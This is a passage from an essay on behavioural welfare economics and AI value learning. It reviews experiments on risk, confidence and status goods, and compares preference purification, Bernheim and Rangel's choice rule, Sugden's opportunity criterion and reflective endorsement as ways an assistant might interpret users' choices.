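To find out why people felt unsure, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants a list of eight possible reasons, each explained with a story about Chris, a man choosing between two social events. Chris might not have understood the invitations, for example, or might not have thought about what he wants from the evening. Both reasons suggest he could choose better. He might also be nearly indifferent between the events, or have picked one that could turn out badly through no fault of his, and neither would mean he had reasoned badly.

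For gambles, a reason implying that a better choice was possible ranked first in only 22% of cases, while another kind of reason ranked first in 87%. Both figures include ties. The most common reason, at 50%, was that the chosen option was risky. People who gamble know they may lose, and many report this as low confidence. That would explain why bold choices look suspect under the confidence test.

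In the risk-free tasks, reasons that implied room for improvement ranked first 52% of the time, so the same rating means different things in different settings. The researchers then asked 349 more participants how certain they were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and information, a more careful question taken from other work by Enke and colleagues. The share for gambles rose from 22% to 38%, still well below the 81% for the other reasons.

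These experiments did not involve delays, but they weaken the case for treating low confidence as evidence that apparent impatience is a mistake. A saver who chooses to wait for $550 may report low confidence because the bank might fail, or because they do not know how much they will need money next year. Neither doubt means the saver has reasoned badly. Evidence from tasks without any delay avoids this problem, but it still depends on people making the same error in tasks with and without delays.

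### When people notice that there is no risk

In one version of the main experiment, people described what each ticket would pay just before choosing. For 12% of the risk-free tasks, they described at least one option as a gamble. In those tasks, they took the supposedly safe option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. In the other risk-free tasks, the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and zero that correct choices would produce.

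Much of the match with real gambles therefore came from people who mistakenly thought the task involved risk. To test this further, Bernheim and colleagues added a notice in a red box saying that the task involved no risk. They also ran a version closer to Oprea's, with his comprehension questions and the same display for both kinds of task.

| Version | Safer option, with risk | "Safe" option, without risk | Common ratio effect, with risk | Common ratio effect, without risk |
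|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices first, descriptions later | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Descriptions first | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Notice in a red box | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 |
| Display like Oprea's | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Display like Oprea's, with a reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |

Caution about real gambles hardly changed, while its counterpart in the risk-free tasks shrank and, in the last version, almost disappeared.

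The version with Oprea's questions also tests his view that people who answer wrongly put in little effort and use the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, people who answered every question correctly should have been less cautious about gambles. Instead, they were slightly more cautious, choosing the safer option 81% of the time, compared with 75% for everyone else. In the risk-free tasks, they took the "safe" option 49% of the time, almost exactly the correct rate. In Oprea's own data, however, people who made errors showed somewhat stronger patterns on gambles, so the question remains open.

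People also seem to approach the two kinds of task differently. In the experiment with the red box, 82% said they had done some arithmetic in the risk-free tasks, but only 48% said so about the gambles. Many of their descriptions of the arithmetic they did with gambles contained no arithmetic. This counts against the idea that people try to do the same calculation in both tasks and get it wrong in the same way, though it relies on people remembering how they decided.

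A small match remained in some versions of the experiment. Bernheim and colleagues think that some people relied on their feelings about gambles to avoid doing arithmetic, and that others disliked being unsure of their calculations. Neither explanation would make caution about real gambles an error.

Their results do not overturn everything Oprea found. The gambles offered only gains, of no more than about $30, so the experiments did not test loss aversion. Even after being reminded that there was no risk, people shown the display like Oprea's chose the smaller sum in 27% of the risk-free tasks. Those errors no longer resembled caution, but they are a reason not to assume that anyone's choice between two gambles accurately reflects what they want.

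### Could evidence show that an aim is wrong?

Bernheim and colleagues say a person makes a failure of judgment when their true objectives are u but they act on some other objective, v. This is different from misunderstanding the options or failing to pick the best one. The definition is precise, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove such a failure with objective evidence.

One claim is that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. A researcher might show that drinkers care about their health but never think about it, that they underestimate the risk of disease, or that they do not realise how disease would affect their lives. Each finding would be good evidence that they drink too much, but it would show that they overlooked or misunderstood something, not that they gave their health too little weight. If someone knows all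 the consequences and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, repeating those consequences does not prove that person wrong.

People can, however, doubt their own judgment. One of the eight reasons on the researchers' list was that the person hadn't thought carefully about what they wanted, and the researchers count this as a sign that the person sees room for improvement. A saver who gave that reason would provide evidence about their aims that no outside test could. It would show that their aims were unsettled, but not which aims they ought to have.

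Failures to find the best option are easier to prove in principle, but only where people agree on what "best" means. Mirror tasks meet this condition because almost everyone would rather have $22.50 than $19. Treating the larger sum as better is a normative assumption, though an uncontroversial one, and without it even choosing the smaller sum would not count as an error. In the saver's choice between $500 today and $550 in a year, people don't agree on which option is better. An experimenter can create agreement by paying both sums on the same day, but that removes the wait, which may be what the saver cares about.

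## Is caring about status an error, a value or a problem between people?

Many people would accept a lower income if it left them better off than those around them. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) gave respondents a hypothetical choice between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases, so the larger income would buy twice as much. About half of the respondents chose the smaller income.

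Rank matters more for some goods than for others. Robert Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would rather have four weeks' holiday while others get six than two weeks while others get one. Frank calls housing a positional good, because how people judge their own house depends heavily on the houses others have, and calls holidays nonpositional. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (2007) found much the same in a random sample of Swedes, who cared a lot about their relative income and cars but not about relative leisure or car safety.

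These answers probably overstate how much people care about rank for its own sake. Someone who earns half as much as the neighbours may lose every auction for a house near a good school, and a respondent could choose the $50,000 just to avoid that.

### Paying for a purple card

*Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) came closer to isolating the desire for status, using an experiment with a large Indonesian bank. New customers needed an income of about $35,500 to qualify for the bank's dark purple platinum card, which put them near the top of the country's income distribution. The researchers offered a paid upgrade to 835 customers. Some could buy the platinum card, while others could buy all its benefits on an ordinary-looking card. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered the plain version. Calling back people who had refused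 the plain version and offering them a 25% discount raised its take-up by only 3.7 percentage points.

Platinum customers were also more likely to use their card in bars and restaurants, where others could see it. When they paid with it in restaurants, 48% of them gave up discounts or cash back they could have received by using another of their cards. So there is good evidence that some customers pay for status, although about four in five turned down the platinum card.

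In a second experiment, the researchers offered 93 platinum customers a more expensive diamond card that worked the same way. Among customers who also learned that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, 41% accepted, compared with 22% of those who weren't told. Existing customers apparently lost something they valued when poorer people could get the same card. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anything from almost zero to nearly 40 percentage points.

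### Respect and superiority

Psychologists often use "status" to mean something broader than income or possessions. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. They reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. This desire does not seem to be just a wish to belong, because people with more status report greater well-being even when researchers control for how well others accept them.

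Their evidence that the desire for status is universal is thinner, and they call cross-cultural research on status scant. One study they cite found that people who felt respected reported greater well-being across 123 countries. In another, people in five countries gave up money to win applause, though the amount varied by country. Studies of whether people mind others having higher incomes give more mixed results in poor countries than in rich Western ones.

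The 123-country result shows that respect matters to people almost everywhere, but not that they want more of it than others get. *Striving for superiority* reports that they do. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had it. A system that serves many people could give all of them respect, but it could not give each of them more than the others, so it would have to choose who gets more.

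### Why the usual tests find nothing

Suppose a worker values each situation at their own income minus half of what others earn. Solnick and Hemenway's two options are then worth

50,000 − 0.5 × 25,000 = 37,500

100,000 − 0.5 × 200,000 = 0

so the worker takes the $50,000. Any weight on other people's income above 2/7, or about 0.29, leads to the same choice.

This worker can pass every test for error that researchers have applied to discounting and risk. The rule gives each situation a single number, so a worker who ranks gambles by the average of these numbers obeys the axioms of expected utility. The rule ignores when the money arrives, so the worker's plans don't reverse as time passes. The worker can also state both incomes correctly and be entirely confident. Oprea's method has no equivalent here, because removing the other people from this choice would also remove the rank.

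People who want status can still be wrong about how to get it. When Bursztyn and colleagues showed the bank's gold and platinum cards to 500 people outside markets around Jakarta, only 59% correctly picked the one that required the higher income, and half would have been right by guessing. A customer who thinks everybody recognises the platinum card is mistaken, and an assistant could point this out. The customer might then decide not to buy the card, but would probably want status as much as before.

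### How two people can both lose without a mistake

In a simple example, two neighbours, Ana and Ben, can each spend 10 on a display of wealth, such as a flashier car. If only one does, that person gains 15 in status and the other loses 15. If both do, the effects on status cancel out.

| | Ben does not display | Ben displays |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not display | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −15, Ben 5 |
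| Ana displays | Ana 5, Ben −15 | Ana −10, Ben −10 |

If Ben doesn't display, Ana gets 5 by displaying and 0 otherwise. If he does, she gets −10 by displaying and −15 otherwise. She is better off by 5 if she displays, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. Both therefore display and get −10 each, although each would have got 0 if neither had displayed.

Neither has made an error, because each knows all the figures and chooses the best available option. Neither choice is therefore improvable in Bernheim and colleagues' sense. The loss comes from the effect of each person's spending on the other, which Frank calls a positional externality.

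A value learner could learn both people's values perfectly and still make this worse. If Ben is displaying, helping Ana display raises her result from −15 to −10, and helping Ben does the same for him if Ana is displaying. A system that assessed each request separately would count two gains of 5, even though each user would end up 10 worse off than if neither had displayed.

Frank compares such contests to arms races, and points out that they happen only when rank matters more for some goods than for others. Suppose Ana would otherwise spend the 10 on time off, and that she would lose 15 in status by having less time off than Ben. If she displayed and Ben didn't, the 15 she gained in status from the display would be cancelled by the 15 she lost from having less time off, and she would still have spent the 10, so she wouldn't do it. Frank's argument therefore relies heavily on the survey answers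 about houses and holidays, which suggest that people spend too much on housing and take too little leisure.

Frank's evidence that this happens on a large scale is suggestive. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that standard theories predict. He thinks when the rich build bigger houses, people slightly less rich start to want bigger ones too, and so on down the income scale. He also notes that counties with more unequal earnings have higher house prices and more bankruptcies. But easier mortgages could also have made houses bigger, and unequal counties differ from equal ones in many other ways.

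### Counting the desire in full

A system that serves both Ana and Ben could add up their results, status included. The total is 0 if neither displays, −10 if one does and −20 if both do, so the best outcome is that neither does. The system can therefore count the desire for status in full without granting every request that comes from it. If losing status hurts more than gaining it pleases, as some studies in Anderson and colleagues' review suggest, displays look even worse.

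A problem arises when one person can gain while the others lose only rank. Suppose a company could give one worker $1,000 from a fund that would otherwise lapse, and each of three colleagues would mind this as much as losing $400. The total is 1,000 − 3 × 400 = −200, so a system that adds up these gains and losses would let the money lapse. Many people would find this unacceptable even if the colleagues' feelings were sincere and consistent.

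### Excluding envy

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a utilitarianism based on people's preferences, would have ignored the colleagues' envy. He thought that our moral duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences based on envy, malice, resentment and sadism from the utilitarian calculation. He excluded even those that would survive full information and careful reasoning, so he was not excluding them as errors.

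This rule applies less clearly to status. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* lists social status among the things people ordinarily want, along with success and other people's love and respect. Perhaps the rule should exclude the desire for others to have less but keep the desire to be well regarded. But in the display game, Ana's gain is Ben's loss, so she would buy the same car whether she wanted to raise her own status or lower his. A value learner could not tell from the purchase whether to exclude her desire.

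Excluding envy might not stop the contest, either. Frank agrees that we should teach children not to envy others, but he thinks envy is a minor cause of positional arms races. A family that spends less on housing than its neighbours may have to send its children to a below-average school, even if it doesn't envy them.

A system could go further and ignore status altogether, but it would then miss the harm of humiliation. If an employer proposed to publish a ranking of all its staff from best to worst, the system would give no weight to how the people at the bottom felt. The desire for status may also reflect a need for self-worth, which few people would want to discard. In an online experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some participants to describe an event that had made them proud of themselves, and asked others about their media habits. The first group then placed less value on vouchers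 for luxury clothing, relative to ordinary clothing, than the second group did. This suggests that some people buy status goods partly to feel worthwhile, although an earlier version of the test, with 167 bank customers and the platinum card, was too small to give a clear result. If a buyer does want to feel worthwhile, a system that disregarded the desire for status would disregard that need too. It might do better to help the buyer meet the need in a way that does not lower anyone else's rank.

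### Filtering preferences on the person's own terms

In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) also wants to keep some preferences out of collective decisions, but he looks for reasons within people's own wider preferences. He contrasts this with relying on rights, which usually block certain decisions however many people want them. A right might stop a majority from humiliating someone, but Goodin thinks a government has already shown disrespect if it counts the wish to humiliate as a reason for doing so.

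Several of Goodin's reasons apply to status. People may agree to give up preferences that interfere with others if everyone else does too, and Ana and Ben would each gain 10 from such an agreement. Someone may also wish they did not care what the neighbours drive, and if the system ignored that desire, it would be following that person's own view of which desires should count. Goodin borrows another reason from Hegel, who argued that a master gets no real recognition from a slave whom he treats as a thing. Similarly, someone who wants admiration has some reason to want potential admirers' dignity respected, because their admiration is worth little otherwise.

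Goodin thinks people already do some of this filtering when they decide things together. Anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because concern for the community grew during the discussion. A value learner that has data only on Ana's purchases might therefore miss her support for a rule that applied to both her and Ben.

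The filter has no basis for discounting ambition that people endorse in themselves. If Ana is proud of wanting to come first and would win the contest, she has no reason to agree to a truce and no higher preference against that desire. A system that treated her as having implicitly agreed would be imposing its own judgment. It would also need to know why she wants things, which it cannot learn from her behaviour alone.

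### Limiting the contest

Frank would leave the desire alone and tax the displays. With a fee of 6 on each display, Ana would get 5 − 6 = −1 by displaying alone, which is worse than the 0 she would get if neither displayed. If Ben displayed, she would get −10 − 6 = −16 by joining in, which is worse than the −15 she would get by not displaying. Neither would display or pay the fee, so both would end up at 0. Frank says that such a tax no more endorses envy than a charge on pollution endorses pollution. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he adds that many of these contests impose real economic costs on other people, so limiting them is compatible with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict freedom only to prevent harm to others.

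This seems the best of the options when the rivals are evenly matched, because both would want the limit. It is harder to defend when they are not. If Ben cannot afford to display, Ana gets 5 and he gets −15. The fee then improves the total, but it leaves her 5 worse off and him 15 better off. *Cardinal Sins?* finds the same problem in a more general model, where the level of spending that is best for society can leave the rich worse off than the contest did. A system that imposed such a limit would take Ben's side against Ana's and would have to justify this to her.

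There are also practical objections to government action. *Assume the Positional* accepts that positional goods are scarce but argues that various mechanisms already reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for intervention. Competition for status may also move elsewhere, as it did when platinum customers bought diamond cards in response to the lower income requirement for platinum.

A designer could instead try to change what people compete over. Anderson and colleagues describe people who seek status through generosity, hard work or useful skills as well as through expensive possessions. If Ana and Ben each competed by giving 10 to a local clinic, their gains in status would still cancel out, but the clinic would have 20 more to spend.

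## Should choices be cleaned of mistakes before they count?

An assistant has to decide how to use the saver's choices even if nobody can prove which of them is an error. Welfare economists have the same problem when they judge policies by what people choose. Some would correct people's mistakes before counting their choices. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would count a preference only where a person's choices are consistent, and Robert Sugden would stop looking for a preference behind the choices. A developer could build any of these ideas into a value learner as its normative assumption.

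### Preferences without the mistakes

A purified preference is the preference a person would supposedly have without errors of reasoning. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea through their work on nudges, which change how people see their options without removing any. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that Thaler and Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

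Most of this list changes little for the saver. The sums and dates are clear, and the saver may be paying full attention when asking for the $500. But economists usually take complete self-control to mean carrying out the plan, so requiring it assumes from the start that the planner is right.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more limited version. He thinks preferences are evidence of what is good for people, but denies that satisfying them is itself what makes a life go well. The evidence is reliable when people are well informed, thinking of their own interests and reasoning without distortion. When these conditions fail, he thinks economists should try to purify the preferences. He is warier of nudges than Thaler and Sunstein are, because a nudge, unlike an argument, can bypass a person's judgment. But his list of distortions includes myopia, so someone still has to decide whether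 taking the $500 is myopic.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a method that a developer could program directly. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about health risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then sets loss aversion and probability weighting to the neutral values that expected utility requires. Tversky and Kahneman's median student would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if the prize were at least $202. The same correction would lower that minimum to just over $100. A system that applied it to everyone would override much ordinary caution.

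### The agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues accept some corrections. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake because we can safely assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing.

Most of the disputed cases have no such yardstick. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. It is hard to see why being handed a mug should more than double its value, but we still can't tell whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high. In another, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than just after lunch. The time of day seems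 a poor reason for eating a different snack a week later, but it is no easier to say which choice was the mistake.

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences treat a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but flaws in the shell lead to bad information, poor reasoning and failures to carry out decisions. Purifying a preference then means working out what the agent wanted. Infante and colleagues object that psychologists have found no such agent. In a cafeteria, the position of the food affects what people attend to, and so how much weight they give to taste or health. This explains why people choose cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is, and calling either choice an error adds nothing to the explanation.

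Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. A defender of purification might say the slow system is the inner agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help the fast one with difficult problems. We have no reason to assume it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

They also argue that perfect reasoning might not produce consistent preferences. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth. If nothing else settles the matter, and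 he feels Joe's pull towards the food at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by giving in to it. His choices can therefore depend on the layout of the counter, just as Joe's do.

If a rational person must settle on one ranking and keep to it, SuperReasoner might have to pick one arbitrarily, and that pick would not tell us what Joe prefers. The threat of exploitation does little to justify requiring a single ranking. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never swaps anything is safe from every money pump, even though this person will keep cake if given cake and fruit if given fruit.

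This is a convincing argument against assuming that a purified preference always exists. It does not show that one never exists, since better information would give many people a clear answer about energy tariffs. The doctor's method has a more serious problem, because it corrects an error that nobody has found. People who are told that an outcome has a 1% chance will presumably say 1% if asked. They may still choose as if they believed the chance was different, but that does not show that they believe it.

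Infante and colleagues would let the doctor use the method for a more modest purpose, which they call regularisation. An economist whose model allows each job seeker only one home has to pick an address for people who have two, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a developer whose system needs consistent numbers could fit people's choices to expected utility, but could not then tell users that the result showed what they really wanted.

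### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can infer from these facts that Joe would prefer fruit if he were free of error.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer by describing Joe more fully. He also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. Saying that Joe at the mirror knows what he really wants assumes that he can weigh these things correctly and did so only there. Asking him which is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is. They add that even an experiment that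 looks neutral can bias the result, since people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

Hausman's inference seems sound if Joe thinks the cake is a mistake even while he is buying it, because he never endorses the choice. It is much weaker if Joe is content with the choice in the cafeteria and regrets it later at home. The saver may be closer to the second case, regretting the withdrawal a year later but also resenting an assistant that refuses to make it.

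Purification can also be defended without any claim about how people reason. On this view, people are rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came to have them. Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were changed as little as possible to make them fit together. If Joe intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires him to choose the fruit, his intention to take the cake conflicts with those attitudes. Replacing it with an intention to take the fruit makes him consistent.

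This avoids the objection about psychology, but Joe could also become consistent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Each repair changes one attitude, and the two lead to opposite advice. A defender can choose between them using general knowledge, for example that good health usually benefits people. The saver could likewise become consistent by giving up either the plan or the impulse. To choose between those, an assistant would need to know whether waiting is generally better for people, and the economists disagree about that.

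### Counting only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel try to stay as close as possible to what people choose. They describe a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is a condition that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not treat as part of any option, such as the order of food on a counter or the time at which someone chooses. *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options the person would be willing to pick. *G* is the welfare-relevant domain, the choice situations that count as evidence. Then

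*x* P\* *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any (*X*, *d*) in *G* where *X* contains both *x* and *y*

An option *x* is better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The saver chooses $550 in month 24 over $500 in month 12 when asked today, but chooses the $500 when asked in month 12.

| Choices in the domain | Ranking | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither *a* P\* *b* nor *b* P\* *a* | No answer |
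| Only today's choice | *b* P\* *a* | $550 |
| Only the choice in month 12 | *a* P\* *b* | $500 |

The conclusion depends entirely on which of the two choices the analyst removes. Asking the saver which choice should count doesn't resolve this, Bernheim and Rangel argue, because the saver would have to answer at some particular time. An answer given before month 12 is one more choice made from a distance, so it cannot settle whether distance makes people wiser. And if the answer conflicted with one of the original choices, the analyst could ask the saver which of the two should count, and so on without end.

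The analyst also uses judgment to decide what the options are. If "$500 chosen in advance" and "$500 chosen on the day" are different options, the saver has not been inconsistent. But an assistant deciding for the saver can offer neither, so the saver's choices no longer guide the assistant. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option, but when the saver chose would not. This solution is practical, though it leaves little room for people who care about deciding for themselves. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

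Their rule never ranks options in a circle, so if cake beats fruit and fruit beats crisps, crisps cannot beat cake. Bernheim later proved that it is the only rule that meets three conditions: the ranking contains no circles; if the person never chooses one option over another, the second counts as better; and nothing the person chooses within the domain counts as a mistake. Anyone who wants to overrule a choice therefore has to argue openly for removing it from the domain.

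However, the rule can leave a great deal undecided. Suppose someone gives everything after today 5% less weight than today, does not discount otherwise, and values each dollar equally. If the domain includes every possible sequence of decisions, Bernheim and Rangel's formula does not rank $100 today against any sum between about $105 and $466 in 30 days. The range is this wide because someone who expects to stop waiting tomorrow may accept 5% less today, and 30 days of such reductions leave 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the original sum.

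In other cases the range is narrow. Bernheim describes a study of the contribution rates that American employers set for workers who do not choose their own. Workers acted as if changing the rate were extremely costly, and the researchers did not know whether to count this apparent cost as real. The best default rate was similar either way, because only the workers who changed the rate incurred the cost, and their apparent costs were much lower on average.

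### Who has to prove what

Bernheim wants analysts to meet a high standard of proof before they remove a choice from the domain. He argues for trusting people's judgments about their own aims because it is their life and only they know how they feel. The burden is therefore on the analyst to show that a choice meets both conditions in Bernheim's definition of a mistake.

Bernheim thinks a well-known study of sales tax falls short of this standard. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim finds that interpretation plausible but unproven. The researchers' survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, and seeing it on the tag may have changed what they cared about, perhaps by making them think about handing money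 to the government.

Bernheim's own work with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi comes closer to his standard. Suppose one investment starts at $10 and grows by 6% a day for 15 days, while another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, since $10 × 1.06¹⁵ is $23.97, but someone would pay up to $15 for the first and $20 for the second. The gap alone does not show which price is wrong. If they also fail a test on compound interest, though, there is good reason to discard the $15 and keep the $20. If they then turn down the first investment at $17, they miss out on a $3 gain, judged by what they would pay for the second.

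This kind of proof is harder to get for tendencies such as caution about small gambles. When Bernheim and other colleagues compared three tests in 2026, the results conflicted.

An assistant has good reason to require a high standard of proof before a choice is removed as a mistake. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, if an analyst wrongly removes a choice, the assistant may confidently override something the person wants, whereas keeping a mistaken choice that conflicts with a sound one only leaves the assistant unable to rank the two options. But if the person makes the same mistake every time, no choice conflicts with it, and the rule ranks the mistaken option as better.

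### Opportunities instead of preferences

Sugden sees less reason to look for the better option at all. Welfare economists usually write as if they were advising a benevolent planner. Sugden would rather address citizens, who may know that their choices vary with the setting and still want those choices respected. Under his opportunity criterion, as described in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020), a person becomes better off whenever they keep all their existing options and gain at least one more. The criterion ranks sets of options, not the options within them. It protects people's freedom to get whatever they may come to want, without anyone having to predict what that will be.

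A deposit with a withdrawal option lets the saver take $500 in month 12 or $550 in month 24, while a locked deposit offers only the $550 in month 24. The flexible deposit includes the locked deposit's only option, so an assistant following Sugden would choose the flexible deposit and pay out on request. If the choice were between a locked $500 and a locked $550, neither set of options would contain the other, and Sugden's criterion would not rank them.

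The criterion also has trouble accounting for people who want to limit their own choices. It supports offering the saver a lock, since the offer adds an option today. But it gives no reason for anyone to accept the offer, since using the lock removes an option next year. Many gym members did accept contracts that penalised them for staying away, although some of that demand came from confusion.

Thoma agrees with much of the attack on purification but thinks it does not justify going as far as Sugden does. She poses a dilemma about what purified preferences are. If they are real mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own actual judgment, which is implausible for someone who is simply puzzled by a pair of gambles. If they are only the preferences a person would have in better circumstances, they may not reflect that person's interests now. For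 example, a person who already had all publicly available information might not want to read or learn, but that is a bad reason to take away an ignorant person's books.

Thoma's solution starts from what people want for its own sake, such as health, pleasure or security. People combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose, and the desires may be too vague to determine a single preference. When choices conflict without any misunderstanding, each may be a permissible way of combining the desires. Thoma concludes that Bernheim and Rangel are right not to rank the options in such cases, and that their rule can work without assuming an inner rational agent.

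If Thoma is right, some of a value learner's uncertainty is misplaced. A designer might give a 60% probability to the $550 being better for the saver and try to improve the estimate with more data, but on her account there may be no fact to estimate. The assistant would still have to answer the withdrawal request, but it could not justify refusing by saying that the saver would be better off waiting.

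Thoma's reading is less secure where choices agree. If a cafeteria always put the cake at the front, Joe would always take it, and a learner that had seen only that cafeteria would conclude that cake was better for him. Agreement among choices is good evidence only if the settings have varied enough. She also admits that her approach allows others to correct people's choice of means. Some opponents of paternalism would object to that too.

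### When nearly everyone shows the tendency

These approaches assess each person's choices separately, so the number of other people who share a tendency doesn't directly matter. Whether the same person sometimes chooses differently matters more.

| Tendency | Purification | Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Sugden's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady impatience in every choice | Counts, unless the analyst lists impatience as a flaw | Counts | Offer both dates |
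| Present bias that reverses a plan | Usually an error, since complete self-control would prevent it | No ranking until someone removes a choice | Keep the withdrawal option |
| Asking more to sell a mug than one would give up to get it | An error, but with no agreed correct price | No ranking at prices between the two | Let people trade either way |
| Status concern that survives full information | Counts | Counts | Cannot give everyone the chance to come first |

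Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore accepts the tendencies that people show most consistently, which may include some consistent errors. Bernheim discusses a man called Norman who never orders salad. An economist suggests that Norman really prefers salad but orders other food out of habit. Bernheim doubts that Norman has this preference if no setting would lead him to order salad. This argument is persuasive for tastes in food but less so for beliefs, since everyone could misjudge compound interest every time. In that case, though, an analyst can point to the correct answer and remove the choices that depend on the misjudgment. The tendencies left after this step appear in every setting and rest on no false belief, so a critic who still wants to correct them has to object to the aims themselves.

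Status concern also has to be judged across people. Bernheim and Rangel extend their rule to groups by calling one outcome better than another if every member would unambiguously choose it. Ana and Ben, the neighbours who each spend 10 on a display that cancels out the other's, would both choose no displays over two, so the group rule favours having none. If Ben cannot afford to display, Ana prefers to go on displaying and the rule gives no ranking. Sugden's criterion for individuals gives a different result even when the neighbours are equal. It counts a ban on displays as making both worse off, although both would vote for it, because the ban takes an option away from each of them.

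## Should people's own considered judgments decide?

An analyst who purifies the saver's preferences decides which of the saver's choices were mistakes. Under a proposal known as reflective endorsement, the saver decides instead. A tendency is a value if the person would stand by it after thinking it over, and an error if the person would disown it. For example, a saver who says "I like having money now, and I accept what it costs me" is expressing a value, while one who says "I wish I could leave that deposit alone" is describing an error that an assistant may correct.

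### Wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. He compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to quit instead. The other is glad of his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he accepts as his own. Two savers who each withdraw $500 could likewise differ in whether they accept the desire they acted on.

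Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so something more is needed to give it authority. A saver might wish to be patient only because of a thrifty upbringing, and on further thought might disown that wish too. Frankfurt later answered that the questioning can stop once a person commits to a desire without reservation and believes that more reflection would not change their mind. That belief can be false, so the test depends partly on predicting what the person would conclude after more reflection.

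In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should make such a prediction for humanity as a whole. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI works out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Unlike Frankfurt's test, which relies on judgments people already hold, this proposal could count a tendency as an error even if everyone has it and nobody disowns it yet. But a learner cannot observe these better-informed people, so it needs further assumptions to predict what they would say.

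### Regret and shared judgments

Armstrong prefers to start from judgments people make now. In his 2017 post *Normative assumptions*, he treats regret as a main reason people see themselves as wanting certain things and failing to pursue them. Regret about an outcome shows what someone wanted, and regret about the decision itself ("I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it") also suggests that the person chose irrationally.

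Armstrong then asks why people agree so readily that anchoring is a bias. Anchoring makes people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. He imagines that the seller instead compliments or insults the buyer, with the same effect on the offer, and then that the exchange is broadcast publicly. He would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the public insult perfectly rational, with the private insult somewhere in between. He explains this by saying that people tell stories about themselves in which a few strong emotions, such as shame and joy, drive what they do, and that hearing a random number in a quiet room doesn't fit those stories.

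Status concern looks like a value by this standard, since pride and humiliation are central to how people describe their lives. Present bias is harder to classify, because people tell stories both about weak will and about living in the moment.

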